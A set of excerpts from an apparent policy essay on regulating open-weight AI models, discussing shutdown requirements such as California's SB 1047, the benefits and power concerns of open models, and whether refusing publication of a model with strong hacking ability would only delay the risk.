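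A shutdown requirement can also, in effect, ban open weights. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this would deter developers from sharing them. Legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act largely avoids the problem by covering only companies that offer a hosted service or something similar, so it provides no way to deal with a dangerous model that a developer publishes without offering such a service.

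These benefits are a strong argument against licensing every open model, but few of them depend on publishing the most dangerous models. A hospital usually doesn't need a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into networks, and researchers can study many safety problems on weaker models. The argument about power is harder to answer, because if only a few companies may hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on those companies and on the government that licenses them.

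Better scaffolds could take the example model past its hacking limit within a year of release, which is a good reason to refuse permission to publish it. But if other developers, at home or abroad, remain free to publish, an equally capable open model is likely to appear about four months later. Refusal would then delay the danger by only a few months, and people would lose all other uses of the open model during that time. Refusal would prevent more harm if the other countries with leading developers applied a similar limit.
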